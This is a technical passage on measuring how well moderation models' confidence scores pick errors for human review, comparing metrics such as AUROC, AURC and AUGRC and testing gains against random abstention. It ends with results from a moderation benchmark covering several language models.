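- Lottery: 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86
- Perfect ordering: 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 1
- Backward score: 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.84

These match the system errors of 8%, 14%, 0% and 16% found earlier by counting. The score's gain over random review is the difference between its result and the lottery's, q × (p − e). Here that is 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.2), or six percentage points.

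Efficiency is multiplied by the review fraction, so it matters more as that fraction grows, as Kivlichan and colleagues point out. But efficiency usually falls as the fraction grows, because the extra reviews go to decisions the model was more confident about. When people review every decision, efficiency equals the model's error rate, whichever confidence score is used.

### One number for the whole curve

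Researchers comparing scores often don't know how many reviews a platform will be able to afford, so they summarise the whole ranking in one number. The ten decisions give these values:

| Measure | Random | Ten decisions | Perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 0.714 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.300 | 0.187 | 0.065 |
| Excess AURC | 0.235 | 0.122 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.150 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
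| Prediction rejection ratio, all items | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Prediction rejection ratio, automated items only | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |

**Error-detection AUROC** is the share of pairs, each made up of one wrong and one right decision, in which the right decision has the higher confidence. A tied pair counts as half. Three wrong and seven right decisions make 21 pairs. Two right decisions rank above the error in third place, six above the one in eighth and seven above the one in tenth, so the AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714.

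AUROC's baseline is 0.5 whatever the error rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show where in the ranking the errors are. For example, a model might make 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and give all 20 errors slightly more confidence than its 98 least confident correct decisions. Each error would still have lower confidence than the other 882 of the 980 correct decisions, so AUROC would be 0.9. But reviewing the 98 least confident decisions would find no errors, while reviewing 98 decisions at random would find about two.

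A related measure, AUPR or AUPRC, is the area under the curve of review efficiency against error capture rate. Kivlichan and colleagues favour it for moderation because both axes describe the queue directly. Random ranking gives an AUPR equal to the model's error rate, so AUPR can rise simply because a model makes more mistakes. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) reports an example from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. A single network had an error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR of 48.2%, while an ensemble of 100 networks had an error rate of 6.2% and an AUPR of 43.9%. By the prediction rejection ratio, explained below, the ensemble was better at ranking its errors (86.8% against 84.6%). On the paper's other two image datasets, AUPR was again higher for the single network and the prediction rejection ratio was higher for the ensemble.

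**AURC** is the average of the selective risks along the curve:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

where R_k is the selective risk when the model automates its k most confident decisions. Averaging the selective risk column for the ten decisions gives 0.187. Under random ordering, the expected AURC is e. For perfect ordering, Geifman and colleagues derived an approximation. Errors start to appear only once coverage passes 1 − e. When the automated errors make up a share x of all decisions, selective risk is x / (1 − e + x), and integrating this from 0 to e gives

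perfect AURC ≈ e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

With only ten decisions, the approximation is rough (0.050 instead of the exact 0.065). For the 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, it gave 0.04800, and the exact value was 0.04802.

AURC depends on both the quality of the ranking and the accuracy of the model. By this formula, a model with a 40% error rate and a perfect ordering has an AURC of about 0.094. A model with a 5% error rate and a random ordering has a lower, and therefore better, AURC of 0.05, even though its confidence score is useless for choosing posts to review.

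**Excess AURC** is meant to fix this by subtracting the AURC of a perfect ordering. Geifman and colleagues proposed it to allow comparisons between different problems. It gives every perfect ordering a value of 0, but random orderings still get different values, because

random excess AURC ≈ −(1 − e) ln(1 − e)

This comes to 0.049 for a model with a 5% error rate and 0.250 for one with 30%, although neither score contains any information. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, goes one step further and divides by the gap between random and perfect:

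relative AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) / (random AURC − perfect AURC)

Every random ordering then has an expected value of 1 and every perfect one 0. The ten decisions get 0.52.

**AUGRC** also averages over all coverages, but it counts automated errors as a share of all items rather than of the automated items alone. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) introduced AUGRC and named this share the generalised risk. If reviewers make no mistakes, the generalised risk equals the system error, so AUGRC is the average system error over all review fractions.

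They also showed how it depends on accuracy, a, and error-detection AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

To see why, pick two decisions at random and use the second one's confidence as the threshold for automation. AUGRC is the chance that the first decision is wrong and is still automated. The first term covers the case where the first decision is wrong, the second is right, and the first has the higher confidence. The second term covers the case where both are wrong and the first has the higher confidence, which happens in half of the pairs where both are wrong.

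For the ten decisions, the formula gives 0.286 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.105. A random ordering has an AUGRC of e/2, and a perfect one has e²/2. As with AURC, you can't tell from a good AUGRC alone whether it comes from an accurate model or a good ranking. Traub and colleagues intended this because they wanted a measure that improves whenever either the model's accuracy or the ranking improves.

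### Two versions of the prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how well a score ranks errors, with 0 for random ordering and 1 for perfect ordering. A negative value means the score does worse than random. Researchers use the name for two different calculations.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) describes a version in which an oracle replaces each rejected answer with the correct one, as an ideal reviewer would. The error rate is measured over all items, including the replaced ones, so random rejection gives a straight line falling from e to zero. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) contrasts this with accuracy-rejection curves, where the random line is flat. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between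 the random line and the perfect curve. The areas under the three curves are the AUGRC values in the table, so the PRR for the ten decisions is (0.150 − 0.105) / (0.150 − 0.045), or 0.43.

Putting the AUGRC formula into this ratio makes the accuracy terms cancel, which leaves

PRR = 2 × AUROC − 1

When each decision is either right or wrong, this version of PRR therefore contains the same information as AUROC. For example, the network ensemble's PRR of 86.8% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.934.

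The other version measures the average quality of the answers that remain after rejection, so its random line is flat. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) uses this version to compare uncertainty scores for generated text. For right-or-wrong decisions, this version equals one minus the relative AURC, which gives 0.48 for the ten decisions.

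Some researchers also stop the curve early. *ReDAct* (2026), which studies when AI agents should defer, rejects at most 50% of answers, because heavy rejection can inflate the quality of the few that remain. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also mentions reports of distorted results beyond that point. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area* lets the user choose the limit. With a limit of 50%, the ten decisions get 0.49. The three results are close here but could differ more on other data, so a published PRR is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used and where the curve stopped.

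### The dispute over AURC

Traub and colleagues describe AURC as the most common measure of its kind and argue that researchers should replace it. They consider selective risk, the error rate among accepted predictions, suitable at a single threshold. If a medical system has accepted its prediction for a patient, for example, the patient needs to know how often accepted predictions are wrong. But they object to averaging selective risk over many thresholds, because the number of accepted predictions changes with the threshold. One error counts as 33% among three accepted predictions but 10% among ten.

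*UtilityBench* (2026) writes AURC as a sum over errors, which makes the effect easy to calculate. An error in place j adds

(1/N) × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N)

For the ten decisions, the error in third place adds 0.143, or 77% of the total. The errors in eighth and tenth place add 0.034 and 0.010, respectively.

Moving an error up from place j + 1 to place j raises AURC by 1/(N × j). With 1,000 decisions, a move from second place to first raises AURC 500 times as much as a move from 501st to 500th. Either move raises AUGRC by 1/N².

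This means AURC can improve when the ranking gets worse. Compare the original ten decisions with another ordering, in which the errors are in fifth, seventh and eighth place:

| Places of the errors | AUROC | AUGRC | AURC | Errors found in 3 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 10 | 0.714 | 0.105 | 0.187 | 2 |
| 5, 7, 8 | 0.667 | 0.115 | 0.166 | 1 |

The first ordering scores better on AUROC and AUGRC, while the second scores better on AURC. The second is better if the platform automates only three or four of the ten decisions, because it then automates no errors and the first automates one. The first is better if the platform automates seven, eight or nine. Most moderation systems probably operate at high coverage, because the point of automating is to leave few posts for people to review. AURC therefore gives the most weight to low coverage, where these systems are least likely to operate.

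Traub and colleagues found the same problem with real images. On CIFAR-10, they compared a score that a network had learned during training with an entropy score averaged over repeated runs of another network. The first network was more accurate and its score ranked errors better, but it had a worse (higher) AURC. Only four of its 446 errors were among roughly the most confident 27% of its decisions, and those four raised its AURC significantly. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. People often disagree about the right label in moderation, so a few bad labels could decide which score gets the better AURC there.

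They also ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both measures, and the top three changed with the measure on five of them. The choice of measure therefore matters in practice, although this comparison alone doesn't show which ranking is better.

The case for AURC comes mainly from its statistical properties. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what AURC measures when the number of decisions is unlimited. It is an average of the model's errors in which each error has the weight

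weight = −ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of decisions with lower or equal confidence. The weights average 1, so AURC redistributes the ordinary error rate towards confident mistakes. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 4.6, and one at the median has 0.69, a ratio of 6.6. In AUGRC, the weight is G itself, and the ratio is about 2.

They proved that the usual way of calculating AURC from a sample approaches the true value as the sample size n grows. The error shrinks roughly like √(ln n / n), only slightly slower than the error of an ordinary average. When they split test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 items, the estimates moved towards the full test set's value as the batches grew, while a simpler substitute called SELE stayed too low. The weights are hardest to estimate for the most confident decisions, which also count most.

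AURC can also serve as a training target. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned six types of image network on two datasets, using a version of AURC as the loss (the quantity that training reduces). In all 12 cases, the average AURC was lower than after fine-tuning with the standard loss. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0447, compared with 0.0497 with the standard loss.

These results show that researchers can estimate and optimise AURC reliably, but they don't resolve the objection to its weights. The extra weight on confident mistakes makes sense for a system that will automate only the decisions it is surest of. For a general comparison of rankings, AUGRC or AUROC is easier to defend. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant part of the curve when some coverages will never occur. A platform that already knows its review capacity can avoid choosing between these metrics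 by comparing selective risk at the corresponding coverage.

Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, object to AURC for another reason: it doesn't penalise scores that overstate or understate the chance of being right, as long as they put answers in the correct order. They consider this a major flaw because users may need to weigh that probability against the consequences of rejecting an answer. Filling a queue of fixed size requires only the order, so a more serious limit for moderation is that AURC, AUROC and the usual AUGRC count every error equally. *UtilityBench* proves that no measure based only on the sequence of right and wrong decisions can distinguish serious errors from minor ones.

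### Why absolute gain favours inaccurate models

Absolute gain, the difference in selective risk between random and confidence-based abstention, is the simplest measure of the advantage over random abstention, but it is a poor way to compare scores from different models. Suppose two models each automate half of their decisions. One has an error rate of 5%, so even a perfect ordering can gain only five points over random abstention. The other has an error rate of 40%, and a mediocre score that cuts its selective risk to 30% gains ten points.

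A fairer comparison divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (random risk − score's risk) / (random risk − perfect risk)

Hu reports the selective risk and absolute gain of six moderation models at 50% coverage. All six are wrong on fewer than half of the items, so a perfect ordering would bring the selective risk to zero. The normalised gain is therefore the absolute gain divided by the random risk.

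| Model | Random risk | Confidence risk | Absolute gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 9.2 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 8.9 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 12.0 | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 13.5 | 53% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 7.4 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 13.2 | 28% |

Llama-3.1-8B ranks second by absolute gain but fifth by normalised gain, while Qwen2.5-32B ranks fourth and first, respectively. Llama's confidence score removes more errors per hundred automated decisions than Qwen's only because Llama makes more errors. It achieves 28% of the possible improvement over random abstention, compared with 68% for Qwen.

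Dividing the gain by the random risk alone works only when the review queue has room for every error. At 70% coverage, even a perfect ordering would leave Llama with a selective risk of (0.464 − 0.3) / 0.7, or 23.4%. The largest possible gain would then be 23 points, so dividing by the random risk of 46.4% would halve Llama's score.

Normalising also removes most of the differences between measures at a fixed queue size. In the thousand-post example, the queue contains 120 errors when posts are chosen by the score, 60 when they are chosen at random and 200 under a perfect ordering, so the normalised gain is (120 − 60) / (200 − 60), or 43%. Selective risk, system error, error capture rate and review efficiency all give the same 43% because each changes linearly with the number of errors found, so the choice between them affects presentation but not the normalised gain.

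A platform also needs the absolute figures, because the normalised gain alone doesn't show whether a system is good enough to use or whether its review queue is worthwhile. The normalised gain is also unstable when errors are rare. If a model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and people review 300, random selection finds three errors on average and a perfect ordering finds all ten. Each additional error found using the confidence score raises its normalised gain by 14 percentage points, so finding one more by luck can make the score look much better than chance.

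## Running the test against random abstention

When errors are rare, luck alone can produce a large gain. If a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and 300 of them are chosen at random for review, those 300 will include five or more of the errors about 15% of the time, which is a normalised gain of about 29% or more. Showing that a confidence score beats chance therefore requires knowing how much the results of random selection vary, as well as their average.

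### The procedure

1. Fix a set of items with trustworthy labels. Every item needs a label, including those the model will decide on its own.
2. Run the model on all of them. Record each decision, its confidence score and whether the decision matches the label.
3. Choose the review fraction before looking at the errors, ideally from the number of posts that reviewers can handle.
4. Set aside the least confident items, up to that fraction, and count the errors left among the rest.
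5. Work out how many errors random abstention would leave, including how much that number varies from draw to draw.
6. Report the normalised gain with an interval, along with the counts behind it.

A live queue can't meet the first condition, because only the reviewed items get labels. A later section deals with that.

Published studies often skip the fifth step. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, and concluded that confidence-based abstention substantially reduces risk. It gave no figures for random abstention, but we can calculate them from its accuracy figures. On the biomedical questions, gpt-4o-mini was right 48.5% of the time, so random abstention would give a selective risk of 51.5%. With confidence-based abstention, its selective risk at 80% coverage was 56.0%. All six models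 did worse than random on this dataset at both 80% and 90% coverage, by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points. Chance may explain some of this, and the scores did better at lower coverage, since every model's AURC was below its error rate. But for someone who could review only 10% or 20% of the answers, these results give no reason to prefer the score to random selection.

*CorrectGuard* (2026), a study of security guardrails for language models, avoids this problem by drawing a dotted line on its risk-coverage plots at the error rate without abstention. The line shows only the average result of random abstention, and the error rate from any single random selection can fall above or below it.

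### How many errors a lottery leaves

Suppose there are N items, K of them wrongly decided, and the model automates n. Under random abstention, those n items are a random draw without replacement, so the number of errors among them, X, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(X = k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With e for the error rate K/N,

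mean of X = n × e

variance of X = n × e × (1 − e) × (N − n) / (N − 1)

The last factor shrinks to zero as n approaches N, because automating everything always leaves all K errors. Taking the square root of the variance and dividing by n gives the standard deviation of the selective risk:

SD = √( e(1 − e)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

In the thousand-post example, random abstention leaves an average of 140 errors among the 700 automated posts, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Abstention based on the confidence score left 80 errors, more than ten standard deviations below that average, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

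At 50% coverage, the formula simplifies to √(e(1 − e)/(N − 1)). Real results can be less clear-cut. For OLMo-2-7B, one of Hu's moderation models, confidence-based abstention cut the selective risk from 32.2% to 24.7%, a gain of about 0.075. The full test had about 1,400 items, roughly 200 from each of seven benchmarks. The table shows what the same gain would mean on the full set and on a set the size of one benchmark.

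| | 1,400 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 451 | 64 |
| Automated decisions | 700 | 100 |
| Errors left by an average lottery | 225 | 32 |
| Errors left by confidence | 173 | 25 |
| SD of selective risk under a lottery | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Gain in standard deviations | 6.0 | 2.3 |

With 1,400 items, the result is decisive. With 200, random abstention would leave 25 errors or fewer about one time in 40. That might be acceptable for a single test, but someone who tried a useless score on seven such sets would have about a 16% chance of getting at least one result this good.

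### The shuffling test

An evaluator can run the same test without a formula by shuffling the confidence scores among the items while keeping the decisions and their labels fixed. Each shuffled order determines a new review queue, and the evaluator counts the errors left. After several thousand shuffles, the evaluator checks how often a shuffled order left no more errors than the real one.

At a fixed review fraction, shuffling the confidence scores only approximates the hypergeometric answer. Shuffling is more useful for measures such as AURC, whose chance distribution has no simple formula. It can also correct for choosing the review fraction after seeing the results, by comparing the best gain across all coverages for the real scores with the best for each shuffle.

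If b of m shuffles did at least as well as the real order, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this good by chance) is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

The ones added to b and m count the real order, which is itself one of the possible orders. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave them out and report b/m, which is typically too low by about 1/m and can be exactly zero. With the ones included, the p-value is 0.001 if none of 999 shuffles matches the real scores. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, including that no two shuffles are equivalent. Ordinary shuffling can repeat an arrangement, which makes the formula slightly conservative.

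### Why the number of errors matters most

Someone who wants to test the whole ranking, and not just one queue, can use error-detection AUROC. Its chance distribution comes from the rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test. Rank the decisions from least confident (1) to most confident (N), giving tied decisions their average rank. If r is the number of right decisions and R is the sum of their ranks, then

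AUROC = (R − r(r + 1)/2) / (r × K)

In the previous section's example of ten decisions, the ranks of the seven correct ones add up to 43, so AUROC is (43 − 28)/21, or 0.714, as before.

For a useless score without ties, AUROC has a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

SE = √( (N + 1) / (12 × r × K) )

For the ten decisions, the standard deviation of AUROC under random ordering is 0.21. Their AUROC is 0.714, but a random ordering does at least as well 19% of the time.

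When errors are a small share of a large test set, the standard error is close to 1/√(12K), which depends only on the number of errors, K. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) tested 20 language models on 524 items. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 94.3% of them, which leaves about 30 errors, and its AUROC was 0.522. With 30 errors and 494 right decisions, the standard error is 0.054, so the AUROC is less than half a standard error above chance. Adding 10,000 more right decisions would reduce the standard error only to 0.053. With 60 errors on the original 524 items, the standard error would have been 0.040.

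Cacioli's confidence score has only four levels, based on whether the model would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on it. Gemini kept 96.6% of its answers, so many items are tied. Ties make AUROC vary less by chance, so the standard error of 0.054 is too high. If the betting question had separated no items at all, the standard error would be 0.017. The true standard error is between the two, and the AUROC of 0.522 is within 1.3 standard errors of chance either way.

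The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how many labelled items a test needs. The table gives the numbers for a test with an 80% chance of detecting a useful score and a 5% chance of passing a useless one.

| True AUROC | Items needed at a 5% error rate | Items needed at a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4,300 (217 errors) | 1,300 (258 errors) |
| 0.60 | 1,100 (54 errors) | 320 (64 errors) |
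| 0.70 | 270 (14 errors) | 80 (16 errors) |

Accurate models therefore need larger test sets. Cacioli suggests that models above 95% accuracy may need 1,000 items or more for a related check to give stable results. At 95% accuracy, 1,000 items contain 50 errors, which is nearly enough to detect an AUROC of 0.60 but far too few to detect one of 0.55.

### Intervals and comparisons between scores

The chance distribution shows whether random abstention could plausibly have matched the score on these items. An interval for the gain shows how much the result might change with different items from the same source. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws N items from the test set with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the gain on that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the thousand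 posts, where the normalised gain was 43%, the interval would run from roughly 34% to 52%.

A paired comparison of two scores for the same model calculates both on each resample and records the difference. This is usually much more precise than comparing two separate intervals, because an unusually hard resample affects both scores. *ShiftGuard* applied this method to an image classifier, with 2,000 resamples of 10,000 test images. Entropy had an AUROC 0.0003 higher than top probability, but the interval, from −0.00002 to 0.0007, included zero, so the test didn't show that either was better. The paper also combined the two into one score. Adding a third signal, based on how far an image's internal representation was from the average for its predicted category, lowered the combined score's AUROC by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049.

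These intervals account only for chance variation in which images were in the test set. The study's network was trained only once, so another training run might give a different ranking.

Confidence intervals should be wider when a study makes several comparisons. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) made five comparisons and used 99% intervals, so the chance that any of the five missed the true value was at most about 5%. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error by the number of comparisons.

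### Ties and tuning on the test items

Shuffles and bootstraps don't correct errors in the code that ranks the items. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes problems in two AURC programs. One treated every tied item as a separate step on the curve, so the arbitrary order within a tie added noise, especially where many items had a confidence of exactly 0 or 1. The other let the risk drop to zero beyond the last real point on the curve, which favoured scores with a large group tied at the top.

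With a fixed queue, if the model has to automate m items from a group of t tied items containing k errors, the test should count the average number of errors, m × k/t.

One of Cacioli's results may show what happens when ties aren't broken at random. Gemma 3 1B had an AUROC of 0.483, slightly worse than chance, yet keeping the more confident half of its answers raised accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. Ties left in file order could explain both numbers, because file order affects which tied answers are kept but not AUROC. If the file listed easier groups of tasks first, keeping the earlier tied answers would raise accuracy even if the confidence score were useless. Cacioli calls the gain an artefact of the model's low overall accuracy, 60.3%, but low accuracy can't produce a gain by itself, because the gain is measured from that same 60.3%. A lucky random tie-break is also unlikely, because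 the gain from keeping a random half has a standard deviation of about 2 points.

Using the test items to choose a threshold, a prompt or the best of several scores can also produce a false gain. Suppose someone tries ten unrelated, useless scores on the 200-item set above and reports the best. Its gain at 50% coverage will average about 5 percentage points, and will disappear on new items.

The remedy is to make these choices on data separate from the test set. *ShiftGuard* took candidate thresholds from one set of 1,000 images, chose among them using another 1,000, and tested the result on 10,000 more. The chosen entropy threshold left 15 errors among 846 automated decisions (1.8%) in the set used to choose it, and 174 among 8,482 (2.05%) in the test set. Abdaljalil and colleagues instead fixed their thresholds for judging evidence once and used them for every dataset and model.

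A threshold chosen in advance rarely sends exactly the planned number of new items to review, so random abstention has to send the same number as the threshold actually sent.

### Pooled sources

A test set often combines several kinds of content, and a confidence score can beat random abstention just by being lower for the harder kind. Suppose a model makes 25 errors on 500 posts from one forum and 175 errors on 500 posts from another. It is more confident about every post from the first forum than about any post from the second, but within each forum its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

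The 300 least confident posts all come from the second forum and contain about 105 errors. Choosing 300 posts at random from all 1,000 would find 60, so the normalised gain is 32%. This benefit holds as long as the mix of posts stays the same, but the platform could get it without a confidence score by sending 300 random posts from the second forum to review. If it later used the model only on that forum, the score would find no more errors than random selection.

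One can test for this by having the lottery draw the same number of items from each source as the confidence score did. Here it would draw 300 posts from the second forum, containing 105 errors on average, so the gain disappears. The mean and variance of the number of errors left are the sums of the hypergeometric means and variances for each source. In the shuffling version, scores are shuffled only within each source. Hu also checked rankings within benchmarks, and the next section describes the results.

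Testing each source separately gives less precise estimates, since each source contains fewer errors. In Cacioli's results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.717 overall, but 0.965 on one group of tasks and 0.485 on another. The second group had 72 items. If the model's error rate there was the same as its overall rate of 7.3%, it made about five errors, and the standard error of the AUROC under chance, assuming no ties, is 0.13. The AUROC of 0.485 is therefore weak evidence that the score fails on those tasks.

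The selective risk across combined sources is the total number of errors divided by the total number of automated decisions, which is how *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* calculates it. If a model automates 10 decisions from one source and gets 4 wrong, and 690 from another and gets 69 wrong, its selective risk is 73/700, or 10.4%. Averaging the two sources' error rates, 40% and 10%, would give 25%.

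### Folds with different score scales

Cross-validation can create a similar problem within a single source. It divides the data into folds and tests each fold with a model trained on the others. If each model has its own temperature, a confidence of 90% can mean different things in different folds.

In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) used five folds to test models on 917 images of cervical cells. One model's AURC averaged 0.0045 when they calculated it within each fold, but was 0.0072 when they ranked all the predictions together. They attribute the difference to using a separate temperature for each fold. Ranking within folds avoids this problem, and they based their statistical tests on the within-fold results.

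The five folds aren't independent experiments, however, because any two of the training portions share three-quarters of their images. Albzour and Lam therefore advise caution about the p-value of 0.028 they found when comparing this model's AURC with that of a two-model ensemble. There were also few errors, 31 for the single model and 25 for the ensemble. Albzour and Lam report that the single model could automate 18.3% of the images before its first error and the ensemble 72.8%, but each figure depends on the position of a single error.

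### Balanced test sets and live traffic

Hu's test set has about as many harmful items as harmless ones, which prevents a model from looking good by flagging everything. Most platforms see far less harmful content, and this changes the error rate. If a share π of posts is harmful, then

error rate = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × miss rate

OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless posts and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, so its error rate is about 32% on balanced data but 12% if only 5% of posts are harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 84.8% of harmless posts and missed 7.7% of harmful ones, so the same shift raises its error rate from 46% to 81%. The selective risk of random abstention changes by the same amount as the error rate.

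The mix of errors changes too. Misses make up about 85% of OLMo's errors on the balanced set, but only 23% when 5% of the content is harmful. If the model's confidence were low on misses and high on false alarms, the confidence score would do well in the test and poorly on the platform.

One correction is to weight the items to imitate traffic that is 5% harmful. Each harmful item in a balanced set then counts as 0.1 of an item and each harmless one as 1.9, both when filling the queue and when counting errors. This assumes that the harmful and harmless test items resemble those on the platform. It also makes the result less precise, because OLMo's figures would then depend mostly on about 70 false alarms.

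### Wrong labels

The test counts a decision as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label, so a wrong label can make a correct decision look like an error. Suppose 5% of the labels for the thousand posts are wrong, at random. Then 40 of the 800 correct decisions look wrong, and 10 of the 200 wrong ones look correct. The number of apparent errors rises to 230, and the queue of 300 contains 123 of them. Random selection would find 69 on average, so the normalised gain falls from 43% to 34%, even though the model and its score haven't changed.

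Random label mistakes make a good score look worse, but mistakes on ambiguous posts can make it look better if the model also has low confidence on those posts and sends them to the queue. Suppose 40 correct decisions have wrong labels and all 40 are in the queue. The queue then appears to contain 160 of 240 errors, and the normalised gain rises to 52%.

The problem gets worse as models improve. If a model is wrong on 2% of posts and 2% of the labels are wrong at random, half of its apparent errors are correct decisions with wrong labels.

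Hu checked the labels of 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, by asking two language models to relabel them. Overall, the models agreed closely with the original labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for one and 0.87 for the other (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). On the benchmark Aegis, kappa was only 0.68 and 0.61, or four or five disagreements in 25 items. The two models agreed with each other on almost every Aegis item, which suggests that some labels there are wrong or debatable, though two language models can also share a mistake.

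People relabelling a test set should not see the model's decisions, and they should check a sample of the apparent successes as well as the apparent errors. If they check only the errors, they can remove mistakes from the model's record but can't add any, so the model would look more accurate than it is.

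## What comparisons on moderation models have found

The most direct comparison of confidence-based and random abstention in content moderation comes from Safety-Flag, a benchmark that Hu assembled from seven existing sets of labelled text. Hu ran six general-purpose language models and four guard models on it and released every decision with its confidence score. Confidence-based abstention beat random abstention for all six general-purpose models, but by widely varying amounts.

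### Seven benchmarks, one decision

The items cover very different kinds of text:

- BeaverTails has pairs of a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, with labels for 14 categories of harm.
- XSTest has harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with prompts that really are unsafe.
- Ethics has short descriptions of moral and immoral actions, without toxic wording.
- WildGuard has user prompts, including some designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers.
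- Aegis has user prompts and conversations, with labels from a detailed list of safety categories.
- ToxiChat has offensive and inoffensive dialogue.
- ToxiGen has statements about social groups, which people rated for toxicity from 1 to 5.

Hu converted all the original labels to one decision, whether to flag the item or leave it alone. For ToxiGen, ratings of 4 and 5 meant "flag", ratings of 1 and 2 meant "leave alone", and Hu dropped the statements rated 3. Those statements fell between toxic and harmless, so they are probably the ones a real platform would most want people to check.

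Each benchmark contributed 198 to 200 items, for a total of 1,398, and about half of the items in each were harmful. Every model received the same instructions and gave its most likely answer. In the main comparison, the confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option.

### Confidence against random abstention

According to Hu's summary chart, the six models' average error rate on automated decisions fell from 26% to 15% when the less confident half went to review. The table gives the results for each model. We calculated the last two columns from Hu's figures.

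| Model | Risk under random abstention | Risk at 80% coverage | Risk at 50% coverage | Errors captured, 20% reviewed | Errors captured, 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% | 57% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 47% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% | 34% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% | 42% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% | 25% | 64% |
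| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% | 28% | 62% |
| Expected by chance | | | | 20% | 50% |

To get the capture rates, multiply coverage by selective risk, which gives the automated errors as a share of all items, and compare that with the model's error rate:

error capture rate = 1 − (coverage × selective risk) / error rate

For Mistral at 50% coverage, this is 1 − (0.5 × 0.120) / 0.255, or 76%.

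These gains are too large to be due to chance. At 50% coverage, the six gains are about 6 to 12 times the standard deviation of the random result. Even Llama's three-point gain at 80% coverage is more than four times the standard deviation.

Mistral had the largest absolute gain at 50% coverage, 13.5 points, but its review queue captured a smaller share of its errors than either Qwen model's. Absolute gain tends to be larger for models that make more errors. Hu writes that the gains follow the quality of the error ranking, but only the capture rates do.

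A platform is more likely to review a fifth of its posts than half, and at that level the weaker models' scores are of little use. With Llama, reviewing the least confident fifth, or 280 decisions, would find about 164 of 649 errors, compared with about 130 if the decisions were chosen at random. With Qwen2.5-32B, it would find about 108 of 190 errors, compared with 38 at random.

How useful each confidence score is also varies across the ranking. Llama was wrong on about 59% of its least confident fifth of cases, 60% of the next 30%, and 33% of the more confident half. Within the less confident half, its score is therefore almost no help in deciding which cases to review first. Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell across the same three groups, from 39% to 12% to 4%.

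Among these six models, the more accurate ones mostly also ranked their errors better. Two models that Hu added for reference don't fit this pattern. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini was right on 84.7% of items, nearly matching Qwen2.5-32B's 86.4%, but its AURC was 0.093 against Qwen's 0.048. By our calculation, gpt-4.1-mini's confidence score closes about 43% of the gap in AURC between a random ordering and a perfect one, and Qwen's closes 70%.

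The other is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason before it answers. It was right on 81.5% of items, up from 53.6% for the original, but its score closes only 38% of the gap, compared with 49%. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning tends to push the probability of the final answer close to 1, whether or not it is right.

### Gains within each benchmark

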